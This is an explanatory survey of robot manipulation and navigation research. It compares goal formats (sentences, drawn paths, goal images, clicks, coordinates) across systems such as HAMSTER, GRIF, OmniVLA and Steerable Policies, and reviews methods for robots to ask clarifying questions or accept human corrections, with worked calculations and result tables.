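The sentence allowed 16 cells for the apple, but the path can end in only one. The extra log₂ 16 = 4 bits of detail come from the VLM's guess, not from the user. If the VLM chose among the 16 cells at random, it would be right only one time in 16. A plan computed from the sentence and the camera image can't contain more information about the user's intention than they do.

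Requests often require general knowledge, which the high-level model can add. For example, knowing how people eat soup is enough to identify "the object I would use to eat soup" as a spoon. But general knowledge can't determine which of two oranges a user means. A model might guess better if it learned that people usually mean the nearer one, but it would still sometimes be wrong.

A more obedient policy doesn't solve the problem either. Let p be the probability that the path leads to the right orange, and q the probability that the policy follows it. If the policy goes to the other orange whenever it doesn't follow the path, the robot reaches the right one with probability

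P = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.9, raising q from 0.8 to 1 raises P from 0.74 to 0.9. With p = 0.5, P stays at 0.5 whatever q is. With p = 0.3, the same increase in q lowers P from 0.38 to 0.3, because the policy now carries out the high-level model's mistakes more reliably.

Sometimes the sentence does contain the answer, but the high-level model overlooks it. If the user says "next to the left orange" and the path leads to the orange on the right, a policy that also received the sentence could in principle detect the conflict. The RVT-2 version of HAMSTER can't, because Li and colleagues removed the sentence from that policy's input. On the real robot, they also simplified the sentences for 3D-DA to make it follow the path more closely. In simulation, though, 3D-DA did worse without language.

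Even the full sentence might not help much. During training, the path and the sentence always came from the same demonstration, so they never conflicted. Nothing in that training would teach the policy that the sentence comes from the user and the path from a model that may be wrong.

π0.7's policy receives the overall task, the subtask and the subgoal images, which looks like more protection against mistakes. But the world model generates the images from the subtask. If the high-level policy writes "put the apple next to the right orange", the images will probably show the same mistake, and two of the policy's inputs will agree on the wrong orange. Only the user's original sentence could contradict them, and in this example it fits either orange.

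Generating a new goal image every few seconds helps when the scene changes. HAMSTER usually draws its path once, at the start, and Li and colleagues list scene changes among its causes of failure. But new images don't add information about which orange the user meant. The next image may show the same wrong orange, or the system may switch to the other orange halfway through.

Li and colleagues also report cases in which the VLM drew a path to the wrong object, but they don't make clear how often. They attribute 72% of the failures with RVT-2 to the policy not following the path, and 28% to poor execution, such as a bad grasp. For 3D-DA the figures are 10% and 90%. Both pairs add up to 100%, so either none of the failures they counted came from wrong paths, or they left those failures out.

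### Whether people can check the plan

A drawn plan lets the user see a mistake before the arm moves. If the line ends at the right-hand orange but the user meant the left one, the user can move the end of the line. *Action-Sketcher* describes its sketch as a "verifiable contract" between planning and control, which people can read, approve or change. This protects the user only if they notice errors in the plan and the robot follows it.

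In the HAMSTER study, five robotics researchers viewed paths from four models for 48 image-instruction pairs and ranked them by how likely they thought each was to succeed. HAMSTER's paths had an average rank of 1.40, where 1 is best. A version trained without simulated data averaged 2.13. GPT-4o's paths averaged about 3.4, both when it wrote the coordinates directly and when it wrote code to compute them, as in RT-Trajectory.

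This shows that experts can see differences between paths when they compare several side by side. An ordinary user in a kitchen would see one path, perhaps while doing something else, and would have to decide whether it was good enough. The researchers also judged each path against the written instruction. If the instruction was "put the apple next to the orange" and there were two oranges, a path to either would look correct to them, and only the person who gave the instruction would know which one was meant.

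A user can fairly easily see that a line leads to the wrong orange, but a line at the wrong depth can look correct in a flat image. Subgoal images can show more, but π0.7 produces too many for a user to check. It generates a new set every four seconds, so a five-minute task requires at least 75 sets, or up to 225 images. The robot also keeps moving while the world model generates the next set, so the user can't approve each image before the robot acts.

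HAMSTER's failure figures help show whether robots follow the plan. The policies RVT-2 and 3D-DA received paths from the same VLM, but departures from the path made up a far larger share of RVT-2's failures. If a third of RVT-2's attempts had failed, it would have departed from the path in about a quarter of all attempts. Checking the paths beforehand might not have warned a user of these departures.

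How the policy receives the path also matters. Li and colleagues tested two versions of RVT-2, one that received the path drawn on the camera image and one that received it as a separate image. The table shows how many of ten pick-and-place trials each version completed.

| Policy | Usual camera position | New camera position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no path | 3 | 0 |
| RVT-2, path drawn on the camera image | 7 | 4 |
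| RVT-2, path as a separate image | 10 | 9 |

The policy did much better when it received the line separately than when the line was drawn on the camera image, although a person would see the same line either way. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because RVT-2 converts the image into new views of the scene, which can break up a line drawn on it. A plan that is clear to the user may therefore be hard for the policy to use.

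A model that draws its own plan could also ignore it. MolmoAct and Action-Sketcher generate actions from the camera views and the instruction as well as the plan. If the plan in the training data adds no information to those inputs, the model may not learn to use it, just as a policy may ignore a sentence when the scene already shows what the task is. The plan could then look right while the robot did something else.

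*MolmoAct* reports that people can steer the robot by editing its path, which suggests that the path affects the actions. A stricter test would resemble Xie and Alanwar's experiment with swapped sentences. Researchers would leave the instruction as "put the apple next to the left orange", move the end of the path to the right orange, and count how often the robot went to each. If it mostly went to the right orange, the user could rely on the displayed path to predict and correct its movements. If it mostly went to the left orange, the path would have had little effect on its actions.

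## Policies that accept several goal formats

A user would probably use sentences for most requests, and a point or a picture when words are awkward. A policy that accepts several goal formats allows this. It also makes comparisons between formats cleaner, because the same weights are used whether the goal is a sentence or a point. RT-1, RT-Sketch and RT-Trajectory were trained separately, so differences in training may account for some of the differences in their results.

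Researchers have trained policies to accept several goal formats by converting the formats into the same internal list of numbers, by hiding some of the formats at random during training, and by writing every format as text.

### One embedding for sentences and goal images

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used 54,000 recordings of a WidowX arm, but only 7,000 came with instructions. Hindsight relabelling could supply a goal image for every recording. The researchers wanted a policy that learned its movements from all the recordings and could still accept a sentence as its goal.

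The GRIF system has two encoders. One turns a sentence ℓ into an embedding f(ℓ), a list of numbers. The other turns the first image s₀ and the goal image g into an embedding h(s₀, g) of the same length. The policy receives only the current camera image and one of these embeddings. If "put the pan on the towel" and a pair of pictures showing that change have similar embeddings, the policy can use what it learned from pictures when the goal is given as a sentence.

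The encoders learn from the 7,000 labelled recordings by matching sentences to pictures. For each sentence, the loss is

ℒ = −log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / (exp(C⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

where C⁺ is the cosine similarity between the sentence and its own pair of images, Cᵢ⁻ is its similarity to the images of another recording i, and τ is a constant. A second term matches pictures to sentences in the same way. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one wrong pair. If the similarities are 0.8 for the right pair and 0.6 for the wrong one, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both are 0.7, the loss is 0.69.

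The wrong pairs have to be hard to rule out. If they all came from other kitchens, the encoders could match sentences to pictures using only the objects on the table. Half of each training batch therefore consisted of recordings stored next to each other, which mostly came from the same scene.

GRIF encodes two images because an instruction usually describes a change. "Move the metal pan to the left" fits a pair of images in which the pan has moved left, but not any single image of a pan. When the researchers removed the first image, the robot failed almost completely.

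Both encoders started from CLIP, which takes one image at a time. The researchers copied the weights W of CLIP's first layer for the second image and halved both sets, so that the layer computes ½Ws₀ + ½Wg. The result is the same if the two images are swapped, so before further training the encoder can't distinguish putting a pan on a towel from taking it off. It has to learn the direction of the change from the labelled recordings.

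The researchers tested GRIF on 15 new instructions in three scenes. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings completed none of them. GRIF did significantly better than all four comparison policies on eight of the 15 tasks, and about as well as the best of them on the rest. On five tasks in one scene, with ten trials each, GRIF succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 52% for a version of BC-Z adapted to the same data. The gap varied a lot between tasks. GRIF moved the pan to the front in all ten trials and BC-Z in none, but BC-Z was slightly better at putting the pan on the towel.

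GRIF's success rate fell sharply when it was trained without the unlabelled recordings, mainly because its movements got worse. It could still identify the task fairly well. This fits the idea behind the method, which is that the robot can learn what sentences mean from a small number of labels and how to move from a large number of recordings.

However, the shared embedding may lose some of the exact placement that makes a goal image useful. A sentence like "put the pan on the towel" matches photographs with the pan in many positions, so training pulls the embeddings of all those photographs towards that of the sentence. Myers and colleagues also say that their method is poorly suited to instructions about how to do a task, such as "pour the water slowly". The policy takes one embedding at a time, so the user can give it a sentence or a picture but can't combine them.

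### Hiding formats during training

Octo's training blanked out either the sentence or the goal image when an example had both. *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to three formats for robots that drive or walk to a destination. The user can give a sentence, an image of the destination from the robot's point of view, or a position on the ground. Training hides formats at random, and during use the system masks any that the user has not supplied. One policy handles all seven possible combinations of the three formats.

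Hiding formats during training also keeps the policy from learning to ignore the sentence when a position already specifies the goal, because some examples give it only the sentence.

OmniVLA can learn from datasets that have only one kind of goal. It started from OpenVLA and learned from 9,500 hours of recordings from ten platforms. Some of the recordings had no usable record of the robot's controls, or came from vehicles that move quite differently, such as cars. For those recordings, the researchers used other models to generate suitable movements.

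Unlike GRIF, OmniVLA can take several formats at once. A position can specify where to go, and a sentence can specify how to get there. For example, a user could mark a spot on the far side of a lawn and tell the robot to stay on the path. The project page for *OmniVLA* describes tests of such combinations in ten environments.

The formats also work over different distances. With GPS, the robot drove to positions 25 to 100 metres away, but it could use a single goal image only for destinations within about 3 metres. To navigate by image over longer routes, it needed a series of stored images, each showing the next place along the way. Navigation tests that use a goal image and tests that use a position can therefore be quite different tasks, even if the destination is the same.

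Hirose and colleagues report that OmniVLA did better than policies trained for a single goal format. If so, a policy can learn several formats together without becoming worse at each one.

### Image, language and point goals in one navigation study

In *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model*, Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared OmniVLA with their own system on all three kinds of goal. Their "point goal" is a position on the ground, not a point on the camera image.

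Their system doesn't feed the goal to a policy. It uses a world model that predicts what the robot's camera would see along a given route:

1. The system proposes 32 routes.
2. The world model predicts 11 future images for each.
3. A scoring function rates how well each route meets the goal.
4. The system keeps the best five routes, generates new ones based on them, and repeats this for five rounds.

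Only the scoring function depends on the goal format, so the world model doesn't need to be trained on goals. For a goal image, the function measures how similar the predicted images are to that image. For a sentence, it uses SigLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text. For a position, it measures the distance from the end of the route to that position and adds a penalty if obstacles are close.

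The table shows success rates for 150 simulated episodes and 25 real trials per kind of goal.

| Goal | OmniVLA, simulated | World model, simulated | OmniVLA, real | World model, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 37% | 73% | 52% | 80% |
| Sentence | 63% | 69% | 56% | 68% |
| Position | 40% | 50% | 76% | 76% |

The world model had an advantage because the researchers trained it further on 500 recordings from the building where they tested it, and they describe no such training for OmniVLA. But it took 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to compute its next movement, compared with about 0.1 seconds for OmniVLA.

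OmniVLA did best with sentences in simulation and best with positions on the real robot, so the table doesn't show that one format is better. The real-robot results also come from few trials. The 76% and 56% success rates are 19 and 14 successes out of 25. The tasks differed too. For image goals, the robot followed a series of pictures, while for language goals it was given sentences that a VLM wrote from a picture of the destination.

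The scoring function affected success about as much as some of the differences between formats did. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP or BLIP, two other networks that compare pictures with text, lowered success with sentences from 69% to 61% with CLIP and 59% with BLIP. The sentences and the world model were the same, so a format's success rate depends partly on the software that interprets it.

### Writing every command as text

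In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (February 2026) describe a way to give a robot arm many kinds of command without adding any inputs to the policy. They write every command as text, including points and paths, and call the resulting VLAs Steerable Policies.

| Command | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
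| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" | The final result |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" | The next step |
| Motion | "Move left" | A direction, or opening or closing the gripper |
| Path | "Move from [40, 90] to [120, 60]" | Pixels that the gripper should pass through |
| Point | "Grasp the object at [120, 60]" | The place of an object, not the route |
| Combination | "Move left from [200, 80] to the carrot at [120, 60]" | Several of these at once |

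The coordinates run from 0 to 255. Any VLA that takes a sentence can be trained this way, and one Steerable Policy is built on OpenVLA and another on π0.5. MolmoAct also accepts sentences and paths, but its paths always come with a sentence. A Steerable Policy can take a path or a point with no object name, which helps if it would misinterpret the name.

The researchers used Bridge, an existing dataset of recordings from a WidowX arm. Its labels describe only whole tasks, so they generated the other commands automatically:

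1. The VLM Molmo lists up to four objects in the scene and marks them in the first image.
2. SAM 2 follows these objects through the recording. Another network finds the gripper in every image. It learned to do this from only 100 images that people had labelled.
3. A program describes the arm's movements in words.
4. Gemini 2.0 splits the recording into subtasks.
5. Gemini then rewrites each subtask as commands of all the types in the table, using the positions and movements from the earlier steps.

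This turned about 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands without any new recordings of robot movements.

Each time training uses a camera image, it pairs the image with a randomly chosen command that fits that moment. An image of the gripper approaching a carrot might come with "put the carrot in the pot" the first time and "move left" the next. The correct action is the same in both cases, so the new commands, unlike the generated examples of Glossop and colleagues, don't add alternative behaviours to the scene. But "move left" occurs in thousands of scenes and nearly always goes with a movement to the left, so learning what it means helps the policy predict the right action.

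### When a person chooses the commands

Chen and colleagues first tested how much the policy could do with a person choosing the commands. The person watched the robot and could replace the command once two seconds had passed since the last change. To include a point in a command, they typed a placeholder and clicked on the camera image.

The person could use any type of command in one version of the test and only one type in each of the others. The tasks included familiar ones, familiar ones with objects in unusual places such as high up, tasks that depended on left and right, and tasks with objects whose names were not in the training data.

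When the type of command could be chosen freely, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. Each type used alone did better than the task label alone, but none was best on every task.

Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects. A policy that was never trained on the word "wrench" may still pick one up if a point shows where it is, because it has grasped similarly shaped objects.

Motions worked best for tasks that involved spatial relations, and they were the most effective type overall. This is surprising, since "move left" contains so little detail. The researchers found that the policy also used the context to decide how to move. When told to move left with an empty gripper, it moved left and down towards something it could pick up. If it was already holding something, it might move left and up towards a container. When told to open the gripper near a bowl, it sometimes moved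 above the bowl first.

A vague command can produce a useful movement, and the recordings used for training may explain why. In the Bridge data, an arm that moves left with an empty gripper is usually on its way to pick something up. The policy combines the direction in the command with what people usually did in such a scene. If two objects are on the right, "move right" could send the gripper to either, and the person then has to give a more specific command.

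Tasks and subtasks were not the best type in any group of tests, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for a familiar object.

The researchers describe the near-perfect result as an upper limit. The person understood the scene and what the commands do, and could correct the robot repeatedly. A 30-second attempt allows about 15 commands. Even if each command only chose one of eight basic motions (log₂ 8 = 3 bits), the person could provide 45 bits of information, which is about as much as a drawn path with five bends and far more than a task label given once.

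The test therefore shows that the policy can make the necessary movements in response to text commands. It does not show how well a beginner would do, or how well any type of command would work if the user could give it only once.

### When a model chooses the commands

A user would not want to supervise every movement, so Chen and colleagues also had models choose the commands.

In one set of tests, a VLM was trained to read the user's task, explain what the robot should do next and write a new command after every five actions. With this VLM, the OpenVLA version of the Steerable Policy succeeded in 84.6% of trials and the π0.5 version in 83.7%. Ordinary OpenVLA, trained on the same recordings, succeeded in 50.5%, and ordinary π0.5, also trained on them, in 61.3%.

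The gain was largest when the robot had to put a carrot or mushroom into a raised container. Ordinary OpenVLA succeeded 8% of the time, and the Steerable Policy 83%. But across all trials, the closest competitor, a VLA that writes out its reasoning before each action, succeeded 77.5% of the time. The standard errors are 3.4 and 4.0 percentage points, so the difference between this VLA and the best Steerable Policy could be due to chance.

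The other set of tests is more informative about the choice of format. The researchers used Gemini 3.0 without further training and described each command type to it, including its strengths and weaknesses. Gemini saw the earlier images and commands, and chose a new command after every 20 actions. It could use any type except paths, which it wrote badly. To give a point, it described the place in words, and a second request to Gemini turned the description into coordinates.

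In the most important comparison, Gemini received the same history but could give only subtasks. The table shows the average share of each task that the robot completed, not the share of trials in which it finished the task. Each row except the last averages two tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary OpenVLA | Gemini, subtasks only | Gemini, several types, no written reasoning | Gemini, several types, with reasoning |
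|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave only one object on a plate | 33% | 68% | 85% | 90% |
| Sort food and soft toys into two containers | 47% | 50% | 67% | 72% |
| Stack pots | 43% | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Use the left or right container or place | 70% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Move a hammer or a screw | 50% | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| All ten tasks | 48% | 64% | 78% | 84% |

Being able to choose between types raised the average from 64% to 84%, a gain of about three times the standard error of the difference. The written reasoning contributed much less, since the average without it was still 78%. On some tasks the robot did better without reasoning. When stacking pots on a towel, it completed 90% of the steps without reasoning and 65% with it.

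The results for the hammer and the screw show why subtasks alone are not enough. In one trial, Gemini commanded the robot to grasp the screw, and the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini detected the mistake, commanded the robot to release the corn, and repeated the command to grasp the screw, but the robot picked up the corn again and later a mushroom. Gemini identified the problem correctly each time, but the only commands it could give used a word that the policy did not interpret correctly.

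When Gemini could choose between command types, it often switched to a different one after a failure. In one trial, a point led the robot to the wrong banana, so Gemini used a motion command to send the arm towards the right side of the table. In another, Gemini tried a point after the commands "lift the mushroom up" and "move down and close gripper" had both failed to lift the mushroom. A command type that usually works can still fail in a particular scene, so it helps to have others.

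Most of the remaining failures came from sensible commands that did not suit the policy. For example, after the robot had put an object in place, Gemini sometimes gave the right next step, but the robot picked up the same object again. A motion command to move the empty gripper away might have prevented this, but Gemini rarely gave one.

All these tests used a WidowX arm with toy food and kitchenware on a table. The method depends on varied recordings, because new labels can only describe movements already in the data. The researchers say it would not work easily on LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are too similar. The policy receives all its commands as text, so it takes no goal images or hand-drawn sketches. The tests therefore compare words, coordinates and combinations of them, but don't show when a picture would be better.

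In *WorldScape Policy 2.0*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that can take a sentence, a goal image or a video of the task, and can combine a goal image with a video. They trained it on nearly 5 million short segments of recordings with matching actions, instructions, goal images and videos. A segment might show only the robot closing a drawer, so its goal image shows the result of that one step.

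### Sentences and clicks in the same policy

*DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences and clicks as inputs to one policy. The user can give a full sentence, a sentence with clicks such as "pick up this block", or clicks alone. SAM 2 turns each click into a mask of the object and tracks the object as the scene changes. If the user only clicks, the policy receives the text "follow visual instruction" for every task. If the user gives only a sentence, the mask is empty.

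The researchers trained the policy on sentences first, then on a mixture of all three kinds of input. Ending with the mixture helped the policy use the masks in new layouts. When the second stage left out examples with only sentences, the policy lost some of its ability to follow sentences. Researchers run this risk whenever they add a format to a policy that already works.

On a real robot, the policy succeeded in every trial with objects from unfamiliar categories when it received clicks, with or without a sentence. With only a sentence, it succeeded in 16.7% of trials. This agrees with the results for unfamiliar objects in Chen and colleagues' test, although in that test a person could also correct the robot as it worked. It also strengthens the earlier evidence from Point-VLA, which trained separate policies with and without boxes.

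Clicks have an advantage over words for unfamiliar objects, where words are least useful. However, in two of the four versions that the researchers tested, the system merges all the masks into one picture. If the user clicks on a cup and a tray, the policy can guess that the cup goes on the tray, but if the user clicks on two bowls, the merged mask doesn't show which one should go into the other. Adding a sentence to the clicks could settle this, and Yanagida and colleagues recommend clicks alone only for simple, routine tasks.

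### When two formats disagree

A user might say "pick up the lemon" but tap on a potato. They may have used the wrong word or tapped in the wrong place, and a policy that takes both inputs will act whichever mistake they made. A search found no direct test of policies given a sentence that names one object and a point on another, though one may well exist.

Two existing studies test related conflicts, but in each, only one of the two inputs is a goal from the user. Xie and Alanwar's coloured squares come close to being a second goal, but OpenVLA had not learned to use them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changes the object named in the instruction but not the scene, so the instruction conflicts with a familiar layout.

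The tests of OmniVLA, RT-Sketch and π0.7 that combined formats used complementary inputs, so good results on them don't show what happens when the inputs contradict each other.

If the sentence and the point always agree in training, the training doesn't determine which one the policy will follow when they conflict. The same is true of HAMSTER's paths and sentences. Randomly hiding one of the inputs during training teaches the policy to use either one alone, but not which to prefer when it has both.

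Automatically generated labels contain mistakes, so the name and the point conflict in some training examples. If Molmo marks a potato as the lemon, the command may name the lemon but give the potato's coordinates, while the recording shows the arm picking up the lemon. Training on many such examples can teach a policy to follow the name over the point, or to follow the point if the names are wrong more often.

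A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are only two objects, each equally likely to be the target, and that errors in names and points are independent. If the name is right 80% of the time and the point 95%, the odds for a lemon in the sentence and a point on the potato are

0.80 × 0.05 : 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.04 : 0.19

so the potato is the target in 83% of such cases. If the name is right 99% of the time and the point only 80%, the odds become 0.198 to 0.008, and the lemon is the target in 96%. A policy that fitted these data perfectly would choose in the same proportions. It would do so even for a user whose mistakes were quite different from those in the training labels.

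The system's design also matters. GRIF avoids the problem because its policy receives only one embedding, so someone has to choose a format beforehand. In a planner like that of Shen and colleagues, a programmer could add weighted scores for a sentence and a position, and the weights would show which counts more, though their study doesn't test this. In a Steerable Policy, "pick up the lemon at [120, 60]" is a single piece of text, and the relative influence of the name and the coordinates is hidden in the network's weights.

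To test directly how a policy weighs a sentence against a point, researchers would first need to measure how well it follows each one alone. A policy that already ignores sentences in a particular scene will follow the point in every conflict, so those trials would reveal little about how it weighs the two. Researchers could then choose two objects that the policy finds reliably from either input, give it contradictory inputs, and count how often it goes to each object. They would also have to count the trials in which it finishes neither task. π0.5 often finished neither task when a sentence contradicted the layout, so a robot that receives contradictory goals may not choose between them.

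## Catching and correcting a misread goal

If the system shows a predicted path, the user can catch a misread goal before the arm moves. The robot can also ask a question before moving, and a person or another model can correct the arm while it is moving. A separate controller can prevent some kinds of damage regardless of the goal.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. In KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's next step from a written description of the scene.

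1. The language model lists four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E serve as confidence scores.
3. KnowNo keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

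KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using N scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. For each scenario, it computes κ = 1 − (score of the right option). It then sorts the κ values from smallest to largest and takes q̂, the value at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error rate the user accepts. The threshold is 1 − q̂.

With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, the position is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. If the 341st value is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the right option scored at least 0.3 in 341 of the 400 scenarios.

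The table applies this threshold to the tabletop with two oranges. The scores are invented, and the fifth option scores close to zero.

| Option | "Put the apple next to the orange" | "Put the apple next to the left orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Apple beside the left orange | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Apple beside the right orange | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Apple between the oranges | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Left orange beside the apple | 0.04 | 0.03 |

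Two options pass the threshold for the vaguer sentence, so the robot asks which orange the user means, but only one passes for the more specific sentence, so the robot acts without asking. The threshold is lower for a user who accepts fewer errors. At 0.08, the robot would offer three options for the vaguer sentence and still act on the more specific one without asking.

The guarantee is that the right option will be among those kept in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios. It does not depend on how good the language model's scores are, because a worse model simply keeps more options and asks more often. But it turns into a guarantee about finished tasks only under four conditions:

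- The new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.
- The person answers the questions correctly.
- The written description of the scene contains everything relevant.
- The robot succeeds at the action it has chosen.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all requests. Suppose one request in ten is ambiguous and ε is 0.15. A robot that gets every clear request right and silently misreads every ambiguous one is right 90% of the time, which is better than the promised 85%.

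Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The planner chose correctly in 87% of trials with KnowNo's questions and 62% without them. With KnowNo, the robot completed the task in 76% of trials, because it sometimes failed to carry out the correct choice. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Since the planner's best guess was wrong in about 38%, the robot must have asked when its best guess was right in at least roughly 29% of trials. Some of those questions were still worth asking, because when two bowls fit an instruction equally well, a guess between them is right half the time by luck.

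### When the robot may not be able to do the task

KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever the user chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, where the options are movements that the policy itself proposes.

1. The policy proposes ten action sequences.
2. A world model predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes the results in words.
3. A second VLM scores the descriptions against the user's request, along with the option "none of the above".
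4. Conformal prediction determines which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the arm, and later learns from the correction.

VLMs tend to be overconfident here. In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. A VLM that simply scores the options is nearly certain that the right-hand hole is correct. The researchers therefore have it list the user's possible intentions θ first:

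P(y | options, request) = Σ_θ P(y | options, θ) · P(θ | request)

where y is an option. If the VLM gives a 10% probability to a left-handed user, "none of the above" receives about 10%, because none of the proposed movements would suit that user. If the threshold is below 10%, the robot asks.

In a test where a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points on clear requests but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points on the ambiguous requests, or three more successes in 20 trials. The test used diffusion policies, each trained for one task, rather than VLAs.

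On the cup task, a person had to intervene in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% and 16% for two older methods in which the robot asks only for physical corrections. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one time step, and a person needs longer than that to read and answer a question.

### Robots that guess

VLMs that plan for robots rarely ask for clarification unless prompted to. For *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) collected 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each paired with a photograph. Some named an object that was missing or could have meant any of several similar ones, while others were impossible or contradictory. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on 16.5%.

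Across the six models, the rate of holding back was 41.3% when the object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. When GPT-5.4 failed, it most often picked one plausible target without asking. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to hold back, perhaps because it helped them find a way to proceed.

A prompt that included examples and allowed the model to decline raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score to 93.6%. But the robot should hold back on every instruction in the benchmark, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the prompt also makes the robot question clear requests.

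### A VLA that asks

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines asking questions and moving the arm in one system. A two-billion-parameter VLM first outputs a token that marks the request as ambiguous or clear. If the request is ambiguous, the VLM asks a question and takes the answer into account. Once the request is clear, the VLM outputs another token that either starts the movement or refuses the task, for instance because the object is missing.

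The researchers trained the VLM on 1,150 synthetic dialogues, then froze it while a second network learned to move the arm. When they let the VLM keep learning during this second stage, it completely lost its ability to ask questions. Ordinary robot demonstrations contain no questions, so further training on them does nothing to preserve that ability.

One system asks for clarification when it gets an ambiguous request, such as "put the fruit on the plate" when there are several kinds of fruit on the table. Across 11 real tasks with 20 trials each, it succeeded in 82.7% of trials after asking. The VLA π0 succeeded in 79.1% when it received the clear instruction from the start. The difference could be due to chance, so the questions recovered about as much information as a clear instruction provides.

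The requests in the main test were again all ambiguous, so a robot that always asked for clarification would not have lost points. Lin and colleagues also gave their system clear instructions and found nearly the same success rate, but they don't report how often it asked unnecessary questions.

### Needless and missed questions

A fair test has to count both needless questions and failures to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) counts both, although it studies dialogues about which object someone means, not robots. By default, the model asked in 45.5% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 74.6% of the ambiguous ones. A version that asked only when its confidence was low never asked needlessly, but it still failed to ask in 39% of the ambiguous cases.

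If these rates carried over to a robot and ten requests in 100 were ambiguous, the default model would ask about 41 needless questions and 2.5 useful ones. With about 94% of its questions needless, a user might soon stop reading them. The cautious version would ask six questions, all useful, and guess on the other four ambiguous requests.

A robot doesn't need to ask the user a question it can answer by looking. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes cases where the robot hasn't seen enough from cases where the user's intention is ambiguous. If a cereal box hides part of the table, the robot can move its camera to check for a second orange. If it can already see both oranges, looking again won't show which one the user wants.

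*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) argues that when a robot does need to ask, an easy question may be better than one that splits the options evenly. With eight equally likely cups, a question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information if users always answer correctly, but only 0.28 bits if it confuses them and they answer wrongly 20% of the time. "Is it a red one?", with two red cups and no wrong answers, gives 0.81 bits. The paper's system takes into account both how much a question narrows the choice and how easily people can answer it. It identified the right object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes.

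The user can also be wrong about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which studies text-based agents, points out that research on correcting robots normally assumes the corrections are useful. If the user says "the cup is in the left drawer", the robot can check by opening the drawer, but it can't check "I meant the blue cup" by looking around the room, because only the user knows what they meant.

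### Nudging the arm while it moves

A person watching a VLA may notice it heading for the wrong object. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) let users correct it with six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up and down. Their method, Token Steering, needs no further training.

It relies on how the VLA π0-FAST represents movement. The model plans ten time steps at a time and describes the speed of each joint by frequencies:

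Â_k = Σₜ Aₜ cos(π(t + ½)k / 10)

where Aₜ is the joint's speed at step t, from 0 to 9. If the joint turns at a constant speed, Â₀ is ten times that speed and all the other values are zero. The low frequencies therefore describe the overall movement, and the high ones describe small adjustments. The model outputs these values as tokens, from low to high frequency.

When the user presses a direction key, a program computes a constant movement in that direction and converts it to tokens. The program replaces the model's first few tokens with the first few of these, and the model generates the rest based on those tokens, the camera images and the instruction. The user sets the general direction while the model still handles the details.

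Chan and Kao tested how many tokens to replace by asking the robot to pick up "the block" when there were four blocks around a bowl. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

| Tokens replaced | Took the block in the chosen direction | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

One token did not reliably redirect the arm. With more tokens, the policy was less able to refine the movement, and the gripper tended to overshoot.

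The method also corrected the policy when it misread a sentence. On two instructions, including "pick up the green cube and place it in the bowl", the policy took the wrong block every time on its own, but always the right one with nudges. In the nudged runs, fewer than a quarter of the tokens came from the user.

Seven users then tried two household tasks, after up to three practice trials each. In one, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time of successful trials fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the other, the robot had to swap two sponges using a spare plate, and each of the three moves earned a third of the score. The score rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The policy alone never completed a swap because it has no memory of where the sponges started, so its 16.7% is all partial credit.

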